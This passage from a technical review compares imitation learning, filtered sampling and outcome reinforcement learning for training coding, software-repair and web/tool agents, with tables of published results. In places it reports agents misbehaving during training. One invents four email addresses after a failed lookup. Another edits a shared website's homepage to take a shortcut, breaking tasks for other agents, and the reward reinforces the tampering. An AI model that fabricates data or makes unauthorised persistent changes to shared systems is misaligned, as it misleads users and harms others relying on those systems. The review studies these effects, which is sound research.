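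Another arm used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse output. The pairs came from samples collected in advance, so the model learned from failures without new rollouts. In the table, a higher speed score means faster code.

| Training | Mercury, correct | Mercury, speed | EvalPerf, correct | EvalPerf, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 74.8 | 77.5% | 77.6 |
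| RFT | 83.2% | 66.4 | 79.2% | 77.9 |
| DPO, half of the pairs about speed | 85.5% | 72.2 | 81.9% | 87.6 |
| DPO, pairs about correctness only | 87.1% | 71.5 | 87.2% | 84.6 |
| GRPO | 87.5% | 79.2 | 81.4% | 84.0 |
| RLOO | 89.9% | 76.0 | 82.5% | 82.0 |

RFT recovered 58% of GRPO's gain in correctness on Mercury and 43% on EvalPerf. It recovered 47% and 34% of RLOO's gains. DPO on correctness pairs came within half a point of GRPO on Mercury and beat it on EvalPerf, which suggests that RFT lost more by not training on failures than by sampling only once. The comparison somewhat favors DPO, because GRPO was also optimizing for speed. GRPO's correctness on Mercury rose to 90.7% when programs were timed on simpler inputs.

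Although RFT trained the model on only the fastest correct programs, it made the model's code on Mercury slower. Feng and colleagues suggest that the few correct samples on hard problems are mostly brute-force solutions, so even the fastest is slow. The untrained model solved 81% of the simpler training problems but only 63% of those from LeetCode, a site of interview-style puzzles like those in Mercury. Both RL arms made the model's Mercury code faster.

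Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, compared RL with copying a teacher. They started from two small models that DeepSeek had already trained on its R1 model's reasoning. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family wrote 32 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers kept those that passed the tests. Both the SFT and RL arms also learned to write tests that expose faulty programs. The scores are for single attempts at contest problems:

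| Model and test | Base | SFT on teacher's solutions | RL | Share recovered by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TACO | 5.6% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 57% |
| 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 14.4% | 17.2% | 20.6% | 45% |
| 7B, TACO | 14.4% | 18.9% | 24.1% | 47% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 32.1% | 37.0% | 42% |

An RL run that trained the smaller model only to write programs reached 11.2% and 18.5%. Measured against that run, SFT recovered 69% and 68%. Learning to write tests therefore improved the programs too.

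RL kept most of its lead when a reward model chose each model's answer from 32 programs, after the system had discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. With this selection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% on LiveCodeBench before further training, 48.9% after SFT and 53.4% after RL. The first of these scores is nine points higher than the RL model's score with a single attempt. In the grade-school math experiments of Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, sampling removed most of the benefit of further training.

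### Tests that let wrong programs through

Errors in the tests affect both filtering and RL. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive solution walks from each node to the root separately. On a random tree the walks are short and the program finishes in time, but on a tree that forms a single long chain it may run out of time. The naive solution would therefore pass a test set containing only random trees.

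The researchers measured what fraction of the programs that passed each test set were correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest problems, the figure was 96% with the tests in TACO, a widely used collection, and 95% with the researchers' own stricter tests. On the hardest problems, it was 18% with TACO's tests and 56% with the stricter ones. The drop from the easiest to the hardest problems fits the theory's prediction for problems where correct programs are rare.

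He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems in each arm and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| SFT on its own wrong programs | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| SFT on its own programs, unfiltered | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| RFT, stricter tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| GRPO, TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO, stricter tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

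RFT lowered pass@1, and so did GRPO with the weaker tests. The share of gain recovered means little here, since GRPO's best pass@1 was only one point above the untrained model's, or about one problem out of 105. The pass@10 results are more informative. Compared with the untrained model, RFT solved about four more problems within ten attempts, and GRPO with the stricter tests solved nine more.

### A teacher far ahead of the student

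The ranking reverses when the teacher is much stronger and supplies far more data. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model on 1.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and GRPO then added 1.8 points. Without SFT, 30 GRPO updates raised the original model's score only to 24.9%.

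SFT thus gained almost eight times as much as RL from the same starting point, but their training budgets were very different. The RL run drew about 31,000 rollouts, while SFT made three passes over 1.2 million solutions. RL's rewards were also sparse, since a rollout could run to 255,000 tokens and earned a reward only if its program got full marks.

The teacher also explains much of the result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% on the same olympiad, and the student's score rose most of the way to that level. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark related to LiveCodeBench, the student reached 70.7% after SFT, slightly above the teacher's 69.5%. A developer with no stronger model to copy could not have made this gain by imitation.

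Once a model has learned from a strong teacher, RL tends to add a few points. In *X-Coder* (2026), models were first trained on solutions from two large reasoning models. RL then added 2.3 to 2.6 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench at 7 billion parameters, and 3.3 to 4.3 points at 14 billion. In *DRIVE* (2025), RL after SFT raised the score on recent Codeforces contests by 58.3% in relative terms, compared with 13.0% on an easier set, though relative gains look large when the starting score is low.

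Feedback at test time can matter more than either kind of training. Ficek and colleagues gave a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model SFT but no further RL on code, starting from a checkpoint already trained by RL with checkable rewards. SFT raised its score on the 2025 olympiad by about 31 points, to 304 out of 600. Five rounds of submitting programs and revising them using the official scoring raised that to 502, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A version adapted for the 2026 contest scored 535.4 under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

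### Repairing real software, stage by stage

An agent that repairs software has to find the relevant files, edit them, run commands and decide when it has finished. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of RFT followed by outcome RL on such tasks. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a GitHub bug report or feature request and a working copy of the project. Its reward was 1 if its final changes passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for taking too many steps.

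For RFT, the untrained model attempted 7,249 tasks ten times each. About 9% of the attempts (6,548) succeeded, and the researchers trained the model on these for one pass. They excluded turns with badly formatted commands from the loss, since such commands were the untrained model's main weakness.

RL then started from the RFT model and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of attempts that all earned the same reward. The first stage sampled ten attempts at each of 300 tasks per iteration. The second stage doubled the maximum number of turns and doubled the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) to 131,000 tokens. It also dropped tasks that the agent usually solved and tasks it had never solved.

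The researchers tested each stage on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, and on two monthly batches of newer issues from SWE-rebench, which were not in the training data. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@10:

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4%, 31.0% | 14.5%, 40.0% | 14.6%, 36.6% |
| RFT | 20.5%, 43.0% | 22.5%, 45.0% | 21.0%, 43.9% |
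| RL, first stage | 35.7%, 54.6% | 36.5%, 55.0% | 31.2%, 53.7% |
| RL, second stage | 39.0%, 58.4% | 35.0%, 52.5% | 31.7%, 53.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, RFT accounted for 9.1 of the 27.6 points gained, or 33%. Its shares of the gains on the newer issues were 39% and 37%. Some of RFT's contribution probably came from better formatting, as in Chaudhry's experiment, but Golubev and colleagues did not run a format-only control.

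Pass@10 is the share of issues that a perfect selector would solve given ten attempts at each. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model's pass@10 is 31.0%, lower than the 39.0% the final agent solves in one attempt. The RFT model's pass@10 is 43.0%, slightly higher than the final agent's score. On the newer issues, however, the untrained model's pass@10 is about five points above the final agent's pass@1 in both months, but those batches are small. The scores are consistent with about 40 issues each, so one issue is worth about 2.5 points of pass@10.

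RFT's one-third share is not a fair measure of what filtering can do, because the model sampled in one round for RFT and over more than 100 iterations for RL. At 3,000 attempts per iteration, the first RL stage would exceed RFT's total number of attempts after 25 iterations. The low share need not be due to the long tasks, since Chaudhry's one-round RFT recovered even less on short problems. Golubev and colleagues did not test repeated filtering with fresh samples, which the more successful filtering methods in mathematics used.

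Infrequent sampling does not have to hurt performance this much, at least for single programs. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with OAPL, an RL method, on just two rounds of stored rollouts. The model matched DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO, on LiveCodeBench. DeepCoder's training drew roughly 666,000 samples, with new ones at each of 650 updates, and OAPL needed far fewer. If that result extends to agents, how RFT uses its rollouts matters as well as how old they are.

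Golubev and colleagues describe one way discarding failures can hurt. Agents that ran out of context had often got stuck repeating the same actions. Developers commonly drop such attempts from RL training to reduce noise, but then the agent is never penalised for looping and can loop more often. RFT has the same problem, since an agent stuck in a loop rarely succeeds and so rarely appears in the training data. The researchers report no measurements of this effect.

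The second RL stage is harder to interpret than the first because the researchers tested the final agent with twice as much context as the earlier stages. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.3 points, but some of that gain may come from the longer context. On the newer issues, pass@1 fell by 1.5 points in May and rose by 0.5 in June, both within about one standard error. The first stage is the cleaner comparison with RFT because both used the same context length. By that comparison, RFT accounted for 37% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

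### Agents that copy a stronger agent

Several agents trained by SFT on a stronger model's attempts scored close to the RL agent's 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues list SWE-agent-LM-32B, which rose from 14.3% to 40.2%, and Skywork-SWE-32B, which rose from 6.4% to 38.0%. Both have fewer than half as many parameters as the RL agent. These scores alone may not show that imitation matches outcome RL on long tasks.

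RFT, though, tests how much a model can learn from its own successes, while the SFT used to train these agents tests how well a model can absorb skills its teacher already has, possibly from outcome RL. Teacher data does not guarantee a good result. SWE-Gym-32B, which also learned from a stronger model, reached only 20.6%, about the same as Golubev and colleagues' RFT model.

The agents also differ in their base models, training tasks and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Before training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 11.4% in Golubev and colleagues' scaffold but 25.4% in the scaffold of SWESynInfer-72B, another agent on their list. That 14-point difference between scaffolds is larger than RFT's gain. A fair test would use one base model and one scaffold to compare training on the model's own successful attempts, training on a teacher's, and RL.

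### Milestones and second attempts

SWE-bench Verified is now saturated for the best models. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, so the results around 40% are no longer close to the best. The benchmark can still distinguish between training methods on small models, and two studies from 2026 use it to do so. Each compares GRPO with a modified form of RL, keeping the base model and scaffold fixed. Neither includes an SFT or RFT arm, so they cannot update the one-third figure, but they show how much plain GRPO fails to learn.

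SWE-MILE adds credit for intermediate progress, much as Ma and colleagues' ProCredit did for everyday apps. After each change to the code, a copy of the project reruns the tests in parallel. Let $p_t$ be the fraction of the initially failing target tests that pass after step $t$, and $b_t$ the fraction of previously passing tests that the agent has broken. The test score is

$$\Phi^{\text{test}}_t = p_t - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b_t>0] - 0.5\,b_t,$$

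where $\mathbf{1}[b_t>0]$ is 1 if any test has broken and 0 otherwise. A second score, $\Phi^{\text{file}}_t$, measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. Each step earns the change in $0.2\,\Phi^{\text{test}}_t+0.05\,\Phi^{\text{file}}_t$, and earlier steps receive a small, discounted part of later changes.

An edit that fixes two of four failing tests earns a reward of $0.2\times0.5=0.10$. If it also breaks one of 100 working tests, the test score rises only to 0.395 and the edit earns 0.079. Opening the one file that needs changing earns 0.05 if the agent had not come across it before, and opening it again earns nothing. An agent cannot gain reward by breaking code and then repairing it, because the loss cancels the gain.

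| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | Turns per attempt | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% |

GRPO achieved less than half of SWE-MILE's gain on both benchmarks, so a method that recovered all of GRPO's gain could still fall well short of what RL can achieve. Outcome rewards alone also made the agent take about 40% more turns, while milestone credit barely changed the number. However, the milestones use extra information, since the list of relevant files can come from the reference solution. Cui and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, which probably overstates the performance of all of them.

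*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains on second attempts instead. When an attempt fails, the system restores the project to its original state and gives the agent its failed changes and the test output. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a failure followed by a success counts as 0 and then 1. All attempts at one issue form a single comparison group. If three of eight first attempts succeed and two of the five retries do, each success is compared with an average reward of 4/12 among the other attempts, and each failure with 5/12.

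Qwen3.5-4B solved 27.9% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt before training, 38.9% after GRPO and 41.7% after FC-SWE, which has the agent retry failed tasks during training and shows it the failed changes and test output. FC-SWE ran up to twice as many attempts per update as GRPO, which may account for part of its lead. When Liufu and colleagues kept the retries but hid that feedback, the model solved 40.4%, keeping about half of FC-SWE's gain over GRPO.

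The feedback mattered more for the second attempt. For the untrained and GRPO models, seeing what had gone wrong was worse than starting afresh:

| Model | Failures repaired with feedback | Failures repaired by a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| FC-SWE | 19.0% | 17.0% |

In theory, training an agent on its own errors should help when those errors are reversible, and restoring the project makes all of them reversible. The agent still had to learn to use the feedback, which ordinary outcome RL had not taught it to do. The feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, which a user with a new bug would not have, so the repair rates apply only where reliable tests already exist.

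## Controlled experiments on agents that use tools and websites

An agent that pays a bill or orders a laptop has to find much of the information it needs during the task, such as a password, a phone number or the layout of a form. A useful demonstration has to show the agent finding these things as well as using them. Only some of the demonstrations in these experiments do this, which helps explain why imitation worked in some cases and failed badly in one.

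### People using a browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) recorded people answering questions with a text-based web browser and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these recordings. Other people compared pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

Both best-of-n and RL with PPO used this reward model. With the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitation-trained model's answer 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO-trained model's answer over the same baseline 58% of the time. On the reward model's log-odds scale, the gains were 0.75 for best-of-64 and 0.32 for RL. Combining RL with best-of-n gave no significant benefit over best-of-n alone.

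Nakano and colleagues point out that best-of-64 uses more computation per question and lets the system visit many more websites before judging what it found. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, whereas a perfect copy of the demonstrators would score about 50%. Best-of-64 and RL both relied on a learned model of human preferences, so the result is weak evidence about RL where a program checks success.

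### One model, many training methods

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested nearly the whole range of training targets on one 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). Their tasks came from AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps that the ProCredit experiments also used. In each round, the agent writes a short piece of Python that can call any of 457 functions in nine apps, then reads the output. Training allowed up to 40 rounds per task. One task is to remind the user's roommates about payment requests that have gone unanswered for at least 30 days. After each task, tests check that the agent made the right changes and no others.

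The RL runs used only 72 training tasks. The normal test has 168 tasks, and the harder test has 417, which need more complex action sequences and involve apps that never appear in training. LOOP, the researchers' own outcome RL algorithm, is the reference for the shares below.

| Training | Normal test | Harder test | Share of LOOP's gain, normal | Share of LOOP's gain, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
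| None | 39.2% | 21.0% | – | – |
| SFT on reference solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% | −103% | −82% |
| RFT | 47.9% | 26.4% | 27% | 22% |
| Expert iteration | 58.3% | 32.8% | 60% | 48% |
| Preference pairs from fresh attempts | 59.0% | 36.3% | 62% | 62% |
| PPO | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36% | 22% |
| RLOO | 57.2% | 36.7% | 56% | 64% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% | 59% | 75% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% | 100% | 100% |

RFT recovered only about a quarter of LOOP's gain, even though its data was plentiful and well balanced. The base model solved 87 of the 90 available training tasks at least once, and 70 of them contributed exactly 20 solutions each. RFT also capped the number of solutions per problem, which Chaudhry had suggested might help it on the counting problems. A second round of sampling and fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

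Expert iteration, which sampled as many tasks and attempts per round as the RL runs, gained more than twice as much as RFT. As in mathematics, sampling continually was much better than sampling once. Expert iteration also did as well as GRPO on the normal test and better than PPO, so LOOP's 13-point lead over expert iteration on that test depends on the details of LOOP's algorithm, not on outcome RL in general.

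Like RLOO, LOOP omits GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, so attempts can differ by small amounts, which the division magnifies. Suppose five of six attempts score 0.8 and the sixth scores 1. GRPO gives the sixth an advantage of 2.24, more than twice that of a success in a group split evenly between 0 and 1. LOOP gives it 0.2, compared with 0.6 for a success in the evenly split group. When Chen and colleagues added the division to LOOP, its average over three training runs fell from 66.4% to 59.6% on the normal test and from 41.7% to 35.0% on the harder one.

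LOOP also reuses each batch of attempts for several updates, and limits how far this older data can shift the model's probabilities. Applying the limit to whole attempts instead of single tokens cut the three-run average on the normal test from 66.4% to 48.9%. Making each of 1,000 tokens 0.1% more likely would barely count against a limit on single tokens, but it makes the whole attempt 2.7 times as likely, which can exceed a limit on whole attempts and remove the attempt from the update.

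Expert iteration's share of LOOP's gain fell from 60% on the normal test to 48% on the harder one because LOOP itself gained less. Expert iteration trailed LOOP by 13 points on both tests. The drop in RFT's share is too small to interpret, since RFT's score on the normal test varied by 3.7 points between evaluation runs, enough to change its share by about 12 percentage points. More clearly, expert iteration equalled GRPO on the normal test but recovered only 64% of GRPO's gain on the harder one. Chen and colleagues report that expert iteration overfitted more to the training tasks, so the harder test's unfamiliar apps may have hurt it more than the difficulty did.

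Expert iteration also had less information to learn from, because it kept only attempts that passed every test, while the RL runs gave partial credit. An attempt that passed four of six tests earned a reward of 0.67 in RL but was discarded in expert iteration. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in reward rather than from how each method uses failures.

The scores in the table come from each method's best training run. Expert iteration's shares would rise to 70% and 57% if measured against LOOP's three-run averages, but those figures are probably too high because they still use expert iteration's best run.

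### Why copying correct code failed

Training on AppWorld's reference solutions, all of which were correct, produced the worst result in the table. AppWorld's developers had written one program per task to make sure that the task was solvable. To make training examples, Chen and colleagues cut each program into blocks, used its comments as the agent's reasoning, and inserted the reply "Execution successful" after every block.

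The people who wrote these programs knew what the apps contained. In one task, the agent has to read a text message to work out which movie recommendations to send back. A fixed program cannot interpret the message, so the reference solution depends on its writer having already read it. A model that copies such solutions learns to act on facts it has not looked up, which fails when the facts change. The imitation theory predicts that more demonstrations of the same kind would not fix this, because the expert has information the model lacks.

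The demonstrations also contained no mistakes and no informative replies, so they could not teach the agent to read an output or recover from a failed call. There was only one demonstration per task. During training, the agent's score on the training tasks first fell and then rose to nearly 100%, but its scores on other tasks never meaningfully recovered. Chen and colleagues think the agent switched from exploring the apps to reciting memorised steps. They did not test how much each flaw in the data contributed.

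This is stronger evidence against the data than against SFT. RFT also applies SFT to correct solutions, but the model wrote those solutions while reading real replies, and RFT improved the agent. SFT on recorded attempts also raised AppWorld scores in the ProCredit experiments.

### What outcome RL changed

LOOP taught the agent to look things up and to persist. On the tasks used for validation, its habits changed as follows:

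| Behaviour | Before | After LOOP |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Turns that submit several code blocks at once | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Failed calls that the agent never gets to work | 23% | 8% |
| Uses of "dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uses of "assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Early in training, the agent treated the user's friends on the payment app Venmo as the user's roommates. In another attempt, its search of the phone contacts failed because it had not logged in, so it made up four email addresses and carried on. Later in training, it logged in and searched the contacts for the word "roommate". The reward had no term for any of these behaviors. It rose when the task succeeded, and guessing seldom led to success.

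The drop in "assume" was smaller on the training tasks, where the word and its variants fell only from 1.94 to 1.54 uses per attempt. The agent's solutions stayed varied after training. Of 100 attempts at one task, 98 succeeded, and 94 of those used a unique sequence of calls. Chen and colleagues believe this variety kept RL from overfitting to so few tasks.

They also tested GRPO with and without its penalty for diverging from the base model, which limits how much RL can change behaviour. Averaged over three runs, GRPO completed 58.0% of the normal tasks with the penalty and 60.2% without it. On the harder test, it completed 38.1% with the penalty and 39.3% without it. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. They nearly disappear on a stricter measure that requires success on all three versions of a task, where GRPO scored 36.6% with the penalty and 36.7% without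 it on the normal test, and 20.2% and 20.5% on the harder one.

The penalty therefore reduced performance only slightly here, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep a model close to a version they have already examined. But a stronger penalty could reduce performance more, and the experiment did not test whether the penalised model behaved more safely.

### Copying a teacher before RL

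Recorded attempts by a stronger model avoid the main flaw of AppWorld's reference programs, because the stronger model has only the information that the model being trained would have. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's successful attempts, trained it with GRPO, or did both in that order.

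MiniWoB++ tasks use simple web pages and take a good agent two to five steps. WorkArena tasks use simulated office software and take three to ten steps. "New goals" are new versions of tasks the agent trained on, and "new tasks" are tasks it never trained on.

| Model | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 29.5% | 36.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
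| RL only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SFT only | 53.4% | 55.6% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 66.3% | 62.9% | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

RL alone failed on WorkArena because the student had almost no successes to learn from, but training the student to copy the teacher first made RL possible. Without that training, the student succeeded in about 0.08% of attempts at new goals, so only 0.6% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

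SFT alone achieved 65% and 72% of the combined method's gain on MiniWoB++, and 82% and 94% on WorkArena. The shares were higher on WorkArena, the harder benchmark, because RL had stalled there, so they don't show that imitation copes better with difficulty. Even after both stages, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained unsolved, which Vattikonda and colleagues attribute to the teacher's limits and a lack of reward.

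Adding RL also reduced the compute needed for training. Pure SFT needed about 11 exaFLOPs (11 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations) to reach its best score on the new MiniWoB++ tasks, while switching to RL partway through reached the same score with about 6. These counts include the compute used to generate the teacher's failed attempts, which SFT could not use. Switching early worked best, but only after a period of SFT.

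The best RL settings depended on how much SFT came first. Vattikonda and colleagues estimated this by resampling the results of 1,370 training configurations. With little or no SFT, discounting later rewards by less than 10% per step worked best. After a lot of SFT, a discount of about 50% worked slightly better. This is much closer to myopic training, since an action three steps before the reward received only an eighth of the credit. In the ProCredit experiments, by contrast, a discount of just 5% per turn lowered scores. The heavy discount may have worked on the web tasks because they are short and a student that has copied a good teacher may already be able to plan them.

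The researchers left out the penalty for diverging from the base model because early experiments found that it slowed training and used more compute without improving results. Their agents also found shortcuts. In one task, an agent that was supposed to order hardware through a catalogue instead edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The order went through, so the attempt counted as a success, but the edit persisted and caused failures for other agents that later used the site. Outcome rewards reinforced this tampering, just as they had reinforced the AppWorld agent's habit of checking its assumptions, because both led to success.

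### RL without demonstrations

A low starting score does not always prevent outcome RL from working. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in five environments, with no SFT first:

| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with a growing turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Deep Search (questions that need a search engine) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
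| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

The success rate on SciWorld started at 1.5% and rose by 49 points. At the starting rate, about 11% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, nearly 20 times as many as on WorkArena. The untrained model's successes were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. It scored 13% on questions about animals' lifespans and zero on tests of electrical conductivity, yet GRPO raised the conductivity score to 59%. This fits the idea that progress on easier problems can lead to successes on harder ones, although chemistry tasks stayed at zero.

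The gains were smaller on real websites and in search, where Xi and colleagues suggest that good strategies are harder to find by trial and error. The WebArena results are also imprecise because the test had only 50 tasks, and GRPO's gain there amounts to about six of them. On SciWorld, the trained model led the untrained one by only about 7 points when each had 64 attempts per task, so the base model could already find many of the solutions.

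The number of turns allowed during training affected how stable RL was and how long it kept improving the agent. In Deep Search, a limit of ten turns gave faster progress at first, but training then collapsed as the agent repeated unproductive actions. Training with a limit of five was stable but stopped improving the agent sooner. Raising the limit in stages from five to ten avoided both problems. A later version of *AgentGym-RL* tried seven such schedules, and all scored between 36.8% and 39.1%, compared with 34.0% for a fixed limit of five.

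As with AppWorld, the choice of algorithm mattered a lot. *AgentGym-RL* compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across a whole batch of tasks instead of among attempts at the same task. On TextCraft, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 75% with GRPO and 28% with REINFORCE++. With GRPO, it also beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++ in all three environments where the paper compared them. None of these experiments included an SFT or filtered-sampling arm, so they don't show how much of the gain a simpler training target would have recovered.

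### Damage to unrelated skills

Imitation can also harm a model in ways that scores on the training domain don't show. *PivotRL* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, measured how training for one kind of agent task affected a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's other abilities. It compared SFT with a new form of RL that used the same recorded expert attempts.

PivotRL splits each recorded attempt into turns. At each turn, the starting model proposes several actions, and a domain-specific check determines which are acceptable. The check may be a rule for recognising equivalent actions or another language model. PivotRL keeps the difficult turns where some actions pass and others fail, then trains the model on them with GRPO, without playing out the rest of the task.

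PivotRL therefore rewards an action only for being acceptable at that moment, which makes it a form of myopic training. The expert's actions still reflect planning, so a model can learn far-sighted behaviour from them without being rewarded for later consequences.

The last two columns of the table average the changes on seven unrelated tests, covering instruction-following, mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

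| Training domain and its test | Before | SFT | PivotRL | Change on unrelated tests, SFT | Change on unrelated tests, PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tool use, τ²-Bench | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Software engineering, SWE-bench Verified | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% | −6.1 | +0.9 |
| Terminal commands, Terminal-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% | −29.1 | −0.8 |
| Web browsing, BrowseComp | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.0 | +0.5 |

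With a translation test included, SFT lowered unrelated scores by 9.8 points on average, while PivotRL raised them by 0.2. Most of the drop came from SFT on terminal commands, after which the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.0% to 21.6%. The same run raised the Terminal-Bench score by 8 points, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the harm. SFT on web browsing did not lower unrelated scores on average, but it did not improve browsing either. The size of the harm thus depends heavily on the training data.

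*PivotRL* offers a partial explanation. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of every acceptable action $a$ in situation $s$ by one factor, and reduces the probability of every other action by another. Suppose two acceptable actions start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and training raises their total from 0.4 to 0.8. They end at 0.6 and 0.2, so their ratio stays at three to one. If the expert happened to use the less likely action, SFT would push the model towards that one alone. The calculation covers only the situations in training, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on terminal commands will keep its mathematical ability.

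Sampling from the model was not enough by itself to beat SFT. Trained on unselected turns with a reward that required an exact match with the expert's action, the model scored 57.3% on τ²-Bench, slightly below SFT's 58.4%. Accepting equivalent actions raised this to 59.7%, and selecting informative turns raised it to 63.8%. The model learned nothing from 71% of randomly chosen turns, because its proposals for each of those turns either all passed or all failed.

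For software engineering, *PivotRL* also compared its method with ordinary outcome RL, which runs every task to the end. PivotRL reached comparable accuracy with about a quarter of the turns and less than a fifth of the time. SFT on the same data scored 4.7 points higher than PivotRL, so PivotRL's advantage over SFT in this domain is that it preserved the model's other skills. NVIDIA later used PivotRL in one stage of training Nemotron-3-Super, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during that stage. The stage also included other kinds of RL, so PivotRL's own contribution is unknown.

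## Experiments that isolate who produced the training data

One popular explanation for the gap between SFT and outcome RL is that SFT trains a model on text it would not have written. Zhao and colleagues write in their survey of post-training that outside text can demonstrate behaviour that the model would not reliably produce, while training on the model's own attempts can correct its behaviour in the situations it reaches.

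The explanation combines two differences, since the data may come from a person or another model, or from an earlier version of the model being trained. RFT trains on the model's own solutions, so its weak results cannot come from another author's habits, but they could come from using samples from an earlier version of the model.

### The same loss on fresh and older samples

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of sample age. The researchers trained two reasoning models to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. Their method, on-policy SFT, samples solutions from the current model, keeps those that are correct and at most 3,500 tokens long, applies the SFT loss to them and samples again. They derived it from GRPO by removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the division by the standard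 deviation and the subtraction of the average reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, the remaining gradient is the SFT gradient on the kept solutions.

The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The RL arm, ThinkPrune, also rewards only correct answers within a length limit.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
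| SFT on a fixed set of the model's short solutions | 55.6% | 7,892 | 71.6% | 8,089 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

To isolate the effect of the samples' age, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on older samples. In each of seven rounds, the model generated all the solutions for the next 50 updates in advance, then trained on them once. The loss, the filter and the number of questions stayed the same. The model's answers became only a little shorter and its accuracy fell substantially, though the researchers show this only as training curves.

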